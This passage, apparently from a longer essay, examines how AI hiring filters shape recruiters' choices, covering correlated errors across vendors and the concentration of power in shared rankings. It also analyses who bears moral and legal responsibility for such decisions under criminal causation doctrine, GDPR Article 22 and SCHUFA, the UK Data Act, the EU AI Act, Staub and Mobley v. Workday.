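Suppose a filter wrongly drops one good applicant in five. If the recruiter gets a second list from a vendor with the same error rate but unrelated mistakes, only one good applicant in 25 will be missing from both lists. If the second vendor repeats half of the first one's mistakes, one in ten will be missing from both. If both vendors use the same model, the figure will still be one in five, because the second list will omit the same applicants.

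Different vendors' systems may still make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds a large correlation between the errors of different language models, and warns that this could systematically screen out applicants. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that correlated biases in these models also lead to unequal rates of exclusion in hiring.

In the pymetrics data, people who applied to several positions received no recommendations more often than independent decisions would explain. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed a study in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that study, the share of applicants whom every company turned down matched what independent decisions would produce.

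The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that sharing a vendor caused the difference. Kline and colleagues studied only entry-level jobs, and they counted calls from employers instead of recommendations from software.

The pymetrics filters also differed from one another. In the simulation by Bommasani and colleagues, even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of 495 models. She could in principle have found an employer whose model would recommend her, but she had no way of knowing which one. She also could not have weakened the vendor by refusing to play its assessment games, because it had about 3.4 million applicants and its models would have been much the same without her.

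In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture leaves more people out of work. If ninety firms each hire one of a hundred candidates, ten candidates end up without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. A firm whose first choice has gone elsewhere hires the next person on the list, so rejection by one firm needn't mean rejection by all. They allow that some posts could stay empty if every firm pursued the same people. Their argument is compatible with the pymetrics findings, because those count recommendations, not jobs.

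They examine objections about exclusion, candidates' agency, and how much information employers use, but their calculation doesn't answer a further objection about the concentration of power. If all ninety firms share one ranking, a vendor can leave Dana without a job by moving her from fiftieth place to ninety-fifth. If the firms used ninety unrelated rankings, she would lose at most one offer when a vendor did this, and she would probably find work at another firm. Ten people are out of work either way, but one company can determine who they are only when the ranking is shared.

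One advantage of a shared ranking, Hedden and Raghavan point out, is that it may make discrimination easier to find and correct, because the results follow directly from one algorithm. With several algorithms, the results also depend on things like the order in which firms hire. Suppose two firms are each hiring one person, and one ranks the candidates Ann, Ben, Carl while the other ranks them Ann, Carl, Ben. If the first firm hires before the second, Ben is left without a job. If the second hires before the first, Carl is. If nobody controls that order, nobody has power over which of the two gets a job. A shared ranking puts someone in control of the result. Others can then hold that party to account, but a shared ranking is more dangerous than separate ones if nobody does.

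Employers can end up sharing a ranking without anyone planning it. Hedden and Raghavan describe a model by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which two firms can each use their own algorithm or a more accurate public one. In some cases, each firm does better with the public algorithm whatever the other does, but the two people hired are better on average if both firms use their own, because two independent rankings contain more information than one. Each recruiter may therefore have a good reason to choose the most popular vendor, and together they give that vendor power without intending to.

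One solution would be to combine many algorithms into a single score, such as by averaging them. Hedden and Raghavan think this could work at least as well as using the algorithms separately, although they are unsure whether it is practical. Someone would still have to decide which algorithms to include and how to weight them.

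## Who answers for the outcome, in ethics and in law

When someone acts freely, lawyers usually treat what she does as her own act and don't blame the people who gave her the opportunity. This has long given them a reason to hold only the recruiter responsible for a hire. But if a vendor can change whom the recruiter hires, it seems natural to hold the vendor responsible for at least part of the result.

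### The last free act

The legal theorists H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave this idea its best-known form. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article about causation in the criminal courts, quotes their rule that the "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility. The second person must intend to exploit the situation that the first created, and the two must not be acting together. The House of Lords relied on this rule in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* in 2007. A supplier gave a man heroin, and the man injected himself and died. The Lords held that the supplier had not caused the death, because the man had decided for himself to inject it.

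Honoré defended the rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005). A student who passes an exam often couldn't have done so without her parents, her teachers and whoever paid her grant. If they all shared responsibility for the result, the success would no longer be specially hers. Limiting responsibility in this way lets people regard some achievements and failures as their own.

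Earlier people can still have influenced the choice under this rule. Glanville Williams, a criminal lawyer who defended the rule, accepted that outside causes affect human behaviour and said the rule was not "a scientific theory about the universe". So a vendor can have power over whom a recruiter hires even if, under the rule, she alone is responsible for the choice.

English courts do not apply the rule consistently. *Novus Actus and Beyond* discusses a police officer who fired at a suspect and killed the person the suspect was using as a shield. The officer acted freely enough for a civil court to find negligence, but his shot did not relieve the suspect of responsibility for the death. The article argues that courts also consider other factors, such as whether the person who acted first could have foreseen the result.

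In negligence cases, the Supreme Court of Canada treats only factual causation as a strictly causal question, and how far liability should extend as a separate, normative one (*Hemmings v Padmore*, October 2026, quoted in Plaxton, *The dustbin of history?*, 2026). On this approach, a court that excuses an earlier contributor because someone else acted later has to explain why that is fair.

### What the last person has to know

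Hart and Honoré's rule protects the earlier contributor only if the last person's act was informed. A recent English case shows how narrowly courts may read "informed".

In *R v Field*, the prosecution alleged that Benjamin Field had given whisky to a retired lecturer, Peter Farquhar, intending him to die. Field had pretended to be in a caring relationship with Farquhar, who had changed his will in Field's favour. A jury convicted Field of murder in 2019. According to the Court of Appeal (2026), Farquhar drank the whisky knowingly and voluntarily, so the question was whether his decision was uninformed because he did not know that Field wanted him to die. The court held that Field's secret intention did not change what Farquhar was doing, quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial.

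The prosecution appealed, and one issue in the UK Supreme Court's *R v Field* (2026) was whether to reconsider *Kennedy*. LBC's *Church warden jailed over murder of retired teacher to face retrial* reports that in December 2026 the justices agreed that the trial judge had misdirected the jury. Lord Leggatt reasoned that whisky has the same effects whatever the person pouring it intends.

Suppose a vendor secretly wants the recruiter to hire Eli because it earns a fee if she does. By the reasoning in *Field*, this motive wouldn't make her decision uninformed, since Eli's qualifications are the same either way. But if the vendor also removes Dana from the list, it changes the recruiter's alternatives.

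An example from an earlier appeal in *Field* is closer to this. A false friend encourages a weak swimmer to go out to sea and promises to help if he gets into trouble, but doesn't intend to. *Novus Actus and Beyond* rejects the comparison with the whisky but accepts the point about the swimmer. Without a helper, the swim is more dangerous than he thinks. Similarly, a recruiter may believe that she has the five best applicants by her own criteria. If the filter used different criteria, she is mistaken about a fact that matters to her choice. A recruiter who knows which rule removed the other ninety-five is much better informed, even though she hasn't read their files.

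The rule also fits Dana's rejection less well than Eli's appointment. The recruiter decided to hire Eli, but she didn't know Dana's name, and nobody made an informed choice about Dana after the filter. If the recruiter could easily have opened the rejected files and chose not to, she bears some responsibility for that, but she still didn't decide that Dana was a worse candidate.

These are comparisons with criminal law, and few hiring decisions are crimes. The vendor and the employer also work together under a contract, whereas Hart and Honoré's rule concerns people who act separately.

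### Values the recruiter did not choose

Even an informed decision may not be fully the recruiter's own. *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. Accountability concerns who deserves blame, praise or punishment, and answerability concerns who can explain and justify the decision. Attributability concerns whose values the decision expresses. Different people can bear different kinds of responsibility for the same decision, as when a manager takes the blame for an employee's decision.

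Zeiser's example is Susan, a recruiter at a large company. If she read all the applications herself, her decision would reflect her own judgements. She wants a diverse staff but sometimes prioritises specialist skills, and she values a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. To save time, she uses a system that ranks the applicants and recommends some of them. She knows roughly how it works, but not exactly how it weighs experience against education or how it treats an applicant's stated commitment to diversity.

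If Susan follows the recommendation, the decision partly reflects values that she hasn't endorsed. Zeiser calls this an "attributability-gap". It can arise even if the system makes no factual mistakes, because two people can agree on every fact about a candidate and still disagree about what matters. Even if the system's values happen to match Susan's, she has to know what they are before the decision can express her judgement.

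One remedy Zeiser considers is for the system to show Susan its values so that she can endorse them, but common methods of explaining AI outputs are of limited help here. A heat map, for example, shows which part of an image affected a diagnosis, but not whether that part was a good reason for it. Another remedy is to let Susan adjust the system to match her values, which helps more if she disagrees with the system.

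The system could also provide information and leave the value judgements to her. It might report that a mole is potentially cancerous without recommending surgery, and the doctor and patient could then decide whether to remove it, watch it or do nothing. But Zeiser points out that even this information involves value judgements, because developers have to decide what to measure, which data to collect and what counts as fair. In a study by Buolamwini and Gebru, commercial systems for classifying gender made the most errors on darker-skinned women, largely because of unrepresentative training data. Someone who relied on those systems would have unknowingly taken on their developers' carelessness.

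People also rely on scientists and witnesses whose value judgements they can't inspect. Zeiser accepts this but thinks machine learning can be worse, because designers make many intuitive choices that no textbook describes. He also allows that gaps come in degrees and that some may not matter.

His account also needs to distinguish standards that someone else chose from standards that nobody chose. Employees often apply standards chosen by others, such as a company rule that favours internal candidates. A recruiter who dislikes the rule could say the decision wasn't really hers, but it would still express the values of the managers who adopted it. When a model learns a standard that nobody chose, however, as in the earlier example of the risk-taking salespeople, a value judgement affects who gets the job without expressing any particular person's values.

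A shortlist makes Susan's position harder, because she needs to know why the system left some people out, as well as why it recommended the others, to endorse its values.

### Giving the human the system's reasons

Baum and colleagues, whose 2022 proposal Zeiser discusses, think the person who makes the final decision can be fully responsible for it if she has the system's reasons. They are mainly concerned with accountability and want a human to decide so that there is someone to blame if the decision is wrong.

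They give two reasons for wanting this. One is that a person who expects blame is likely to take more care. The other is justice. Their example is April, a Black woman whom a hiring system ranks last because of her race and gender. If nobody were responsible, she would be like someone harmed by a natural disaster, who has nobody to be angry with. But people built the system and chose to use it, so it seems wrong that she should have nobody to blame.

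Baum and colleagues doubt that blaming the developers is usually enough. So many people contribute to a system that it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible, and sometimes none of them could have foreseen a particular result. The developers may even have built the least biased system possible. A human who makes the final decision is easier to identify.

But her presence doesn't guarantee that she is responsible. Someone who flips a light switch and, through a freak fault, electrocutes her neighbour is responsible for flipping the switch but not for the electrocution, because she couldn't have known about the fault. Similarly, Herbert, the manager in April's case, may have good reason to trust an accredited system. He knows that he is rejecting April but can't know that he is discriminating against her, so according to Baum and colleagues he is responsible only for the rejection.

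In a variation of the case, Herbert reads the ten best applications himself and puts April in his top three, but the system leaves her out of its top three. The system may be biased, or it may have found that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without knowing the system's reasons, Herbert can't tell which explanation is right, so whatever he decides is partly arbitrary.

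Baum and colleagues go too far in concluding that a system without explanations is either pointless or harmful to responsibility. They argue that its recommendation adds nothing if Herbert already agrees, and that he can't make a well-founded choice if he disagrees. When two independent assessments agree, however, Herbert has reason to be more confident. If the system has usually been right when the two have disagreed, he also has a good reason to defer to it. But he would then be responsible for trusting its record, and he still wouldn't know why it had rejected April.

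The proposed solution is for the system to give reasons as a colleague would. It should report which facts it relied on, whether each counted for or against April, and how much. In one example, April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. If the system reports only that it would have recommended April without the bribe, Herbert can't tell whether it treats the bribe as evidence of bad character or just ignores her degree because of it, and he might agree with only one of these. With the full reasons, he can work out whether he and the system disagree about the facts or about how much they matter.

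This account is useful for describing what a recruiter needs when she reviews a particular recommendation, but it is harder to apply to a filter. Herbert noticed the disagreement because he had read April's application, but the recruiter with five names hasn't read Dana's. Reading explanations for all ninety-five rejected applicants would take more than an hour and a half at one minute each. An explanation of the general rule would be quicker to read, though it might not reveal an odd result in a particular case.

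Many current methods explain a complex model by building a simpler one that gives similar answers for similar cases, so the reasons Herbert reads may only approximate how the system reached its result. Baum and colleagues accept that explanations won't always be enough, and they say that designing good ones is unfinished work.

Their proposal is less opposed to Zeiser's than it may seem. If Herbert learns the system's reasons, disagrees with its values and can overrule it, his decision expresses his own judgement. Zeiser worries that knowing the system's values doesn't help Herbert if he can't act on his disagreement. To act on it when the system filters applicants, he must be able to change the criteria or recover the applicants it removed.

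### Feeling responsible for a narrowed choice

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested whether people feel less responsible when software removes some of their options. The 274 participants monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, such as continuing the flight. Depending on the group, participants could select all six, four, two or one, because a simulated AI system had greyed out the rest as unsafe. They had seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. In the last round, every action led to a crash.

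Participants with only one selectable action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they knew less and had done less to cause the crash. But Faas and colleagues found no significant differences in felt responsibility among the other three groups. Removing four of the six options apparently had little effect on how responsible people felt, as long as they still had a choice.

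This result suggests that a recruiter's sense of responsibility is a poor guide to how much a filter has determined the outcome. She may feel just as responsible for choosing from two names as from six. The study may have missed small differences in how responsible the groups felt, though. Its participants could also see the options they had lost, which a recruiter usually can't. And most of them were probably not experienced drone operators, who might judge their responsibility differently.

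The option to reject everything made little difference. Participants used it in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because doing nothing couldn't solve the emergency. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice. They also warn that if a system left a person with one suitable action and one unsuitable one, she would have no real choice and it would be unreasonable to hold her responsible.

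Restricting people to one action improved their decisions, but restricting them to two or four did not. So the only group that performed better was the one that felt less responsible. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight when a person adds nothing to safety. If an employer keeps a person in such a role, her main function may be to take the blame.

*The Decision No One Authored*, a self-published essay, makes a similar point about people who only approve what a system produces. Human control can ensure that others can trace the outcome to someone. But if that person never judged the standard behind the decision, blaming her for that standard makes her a scapegoat. In the essay's hiring example, the firm can name the recruiter, but nobody has made the evaluation she is supposed to have made.

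A recruiter who approves a list can still be blamed for not checking it if she had time to do so and a reason to doubt it. Other people may share the responsibility. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* notes that observers consider people's authority, their duties and their opportunities to prevent an error, as well as what they did to cause it. By these standards, the manager who bought the system and gave the recruiter ten minutes to use it could deserve more blame than she does.

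### When a score is already the decision

In law, human involvement can determine whether a person has any special protection against an automated decision. Article 22(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. On a literal reading, a company could avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result.

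The EU Court of Justice limited this possibility in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had scored her. The company explained its method in general terms but refused to disclose how it weighted the data. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

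The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the applicant under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

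A high rate of agreement between a bank's decisions and applicants' credit scores doesn't by itself show that the bank draws strongly on the scores. A bank that examined each applicant's income and debts might independently refuse almost the same people. Giving the bank some files with altered scores would help show whether it relies on them, because its decisions would change much more if it did.

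The judgment's reading of Article 22 applies across the EU. In February 2025, the same court added in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court said handing over a complex formula would not be enough. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, partly to make it easier to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract.

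At the company with a hundred applicants, *SCHUFA* matters most for people who reach the recruiter with a low score, if she relies strongly on that score. The ninety-five people below the cut-off have a simpler argument, because the system rejected them before any human saw their applications. The employer would usually have to answer for those rejections under the GDPR, because a screening vendor often processes applications on the employer's instructions, whereas SCHUFA calculates scores for its own business.

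### Meaningful human involvement

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, in force since February 2026, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

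The Act explicitly says that a token human isn't enough, but it doesn't define "meaningful" involvement. Ministers can decide by regulation whether particular kinds of involvement count. The Act also allows more automated decisions than the EU rule. Organisations can generally automate a decision if they tell people about it and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

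The test's result for a shortlist depends on what counts as the decision. If the decision is whom to hire, a recruiter who carefully compares five candidates is meaningfully involved. If each rejection is a separate decision, nobody was involved in rejecting the other ninety-five. The second reading seems better, because each rejection can significantly affect an applicant. British courts may take *SCHUFA* into account, but they don't have to follow it.

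### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems directly, whether or not their results count as automated decisions under the GDPR. It puts the heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Article 6(3) exempts a system in one of the Act's listed fields if it doesn't pose a significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption covers only systems with a limited role, such as performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has already finished, or preparing for an assessment.

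A tool that converts CVs into a standard format could qualify for this exemption. A tool that selects five applicants from a hundred would have difficulty qualifying, even if its vendor describes the selection as preparation, because it affects who can get the job. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Most ranking tools evaluate applicants using their personal data, so they would remain high-risk even if a recruiter made every final decision. A vendor that thinks its system is exempt has to document why.

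Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and interpret its results. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result, or stop the system. Under Article 26, employers must give this role to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

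A recruiter can't reverse a rejection she doesn't know about. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require a hiring system to show its rejected applications, but a recruiter would struggle to oversee a filter effectively without some access to them. Faas and colleagues, citing Sterz and colleagues, similarly argue that pseudo-choices shouldn't satisfy the Act. But Article 14 doesn't require anyone to show that oversight has improved a decision, or that people ever depart from the system's results.

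These duties don't yet bind employers or vendors. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law.

### Biased advice to an unbiased decision-maker

American employment law has dealt with a similar problem among people. Lawyers speak of "cat's paw" liability when a biased supervisor uses an unbiased manager to get someone dismissed. The term comes from a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire, then eats them while the cat burns its paw.

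The leading case is *Staub v. Proctor Hospital*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2011. Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and army reservist whose supervisors resented the time his military duties took up. One gave him a disciplinary warning, and another later reported that he had broken its terms. Staub said the accusations were false. The hospital's head of human resources, who did not share the supervisors' hostility, considered the report, looked at Staub's file and dismissed him. He sued under a federal law that protects members of the armed forces from discrimination at work.

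The court held that an employer is liable if a supervisor, acting from hostility to military service, does something intended to cause a dismissal or similar penalty, and that act is a proximate cause of the result. A proximate cause is one close enough to the result for the law to hold someone responsible. The supervisor's act can still be a proximate cause when another manager uses her own judgement to make the final decision. The hospital argued that her independent review should protect it from liability, but the court held that a review does so only if it leads to the dismissal for reasons unrelated to the supervisor's biased act.

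This result is nearly the opposite of the one in *Kennedy*. The human resources manager made the final decision freely, but the earlier contribution still counted because it helped produce her decision. The two cases don't contradict each other because they involve different kinds of law. In *Kennedy*, a criminal court was deciding whether to punish an individual, while Staub wanted compensation from an employer that was responsible for its supervisors.

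*Staub* remains the leading authority on this kind of liability. Its reasoning fits a filter that a person uses to discriminate. Suppose a manager who dislikes reservists sets the filter to remove anyone who mentions reserve service, and a recruiter who doesn't know this hires the best of the remaining five. Her choice probably wouldn't protect the employer. It might if she found the rejected reservists, assessed them herself and had unrelated reasons for preferring someone else.

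The reasoning in *Staub* is harder to apply if a model learned to mark reservists down without anyone intending it, because the case requires a hostile motive and software has none. Other American laws can make an employer liable without proof that anyone meant to discriminate, if a practice disproportionately excludes people of a particular race or sex, for example, and isn't sufficiently related to the job. In April 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but the order didn't remove applicants' own right to sue.

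### Suing the vendor

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a software vendor can also be liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who says he has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than a hundred jobs through companies that used Workday's screening tools and that every application failed. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he had applied. Workday denies that its software discriminates and says its customers control their hiring.

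American discrimination laws apply to employers and their agents. In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was an agent, because employers had allegedly delegated to it the traditional task of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. The judge contrasted this with software that only applies an employer's criteria mechanically, such as a spreadsheet the employer sorts. She rejected Mobley's claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally.

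In May 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for Mobley's age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over forty. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated. In the first, the judge had to assume Mobley's factual claims were true. Both rulings come from a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow them.

If the agency argument succeeds, the vendor's responsibility will depend on the task employers gave it. A vendor whose filter only checks for the work permit an employer requires could say that it applied the employer's rule. A vendor whose model selects the five strongest candidates would find it harder to say that, particularly if the employer couldn't explain the selection.

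### Comparing the legal tests

These rules give different weight to a person who acts last.

| Rule | What has to be established | Effect of a human's final decision |
|---|---|---|
| *Kennedy* and *Field* | The last person acted freely and knew what he was doing | Usually relieves the earlier contributor |
| GDPR Article 22 after *SCHUFA* | The decision-maker draws strongly on the score | Doesn't prevent the score from being the decision |
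| UK Act of 2025 | The human involvement was meaningful | Removes the extra safeguards if it was meaningful |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | The system poses no significant risk and doesn't profile people | Isn't enough for an exemption |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People can understand the system and reverse its results | Isn't enough without effective oversight |
| *Staub* | A biased act was intended to cause the result and helped to do so | Protects the employer only if unrelated reasons led to the result |
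| *Mobley* (not a final ruling) | The employer delegated part of hiring to the vendor | Doesn't rule out a claim against the vendor |

*Kennedy* and *Field* come closest to treating the last human act as decisive, but even they require it to be free and informed. The British statute and Article 14 mainly concern the quality of the human's role. A recruiter who studies five files carefully may satisfy the British test for the person she hires, even if a different filter would have led her to hire someone else. Article 14 sets stricter requirements for what she must be able to do, but it doesn't measure how much the filter affected her choice either.

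The tests in *SCHUFA*, Article 6(3) and *Staub* depend more on how the earlier step affected the result. In *SCHUFA*, the evidence was that low scores nearly always led to refusals. Under *Staub*, a court must consider whether the decision-maker had her own reasons, independent of the biased contribution. This resembles the earlier comparison of different shortlists. An employer that has kept its applications could test the filter's effect by rerunning it without the disputed rule.

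*Mobley* concerns the vendor's role. An employer could in theory delegate screening to a vendor whose filter never changed whom the employer hired, although an applicant would still have to show that the filter had harmed people like him.

The law also often holds people liable for harm they didn't personally cause. Honoré's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of employers, who bear the risk of wrongs their employees commit at work. If a filter unlawfully excludes Dana, she will therefore usually sue the company, and perhaps the vendor, instead of the recruiter. The company might then try to recover any damages it pays from the vendor under their contract.
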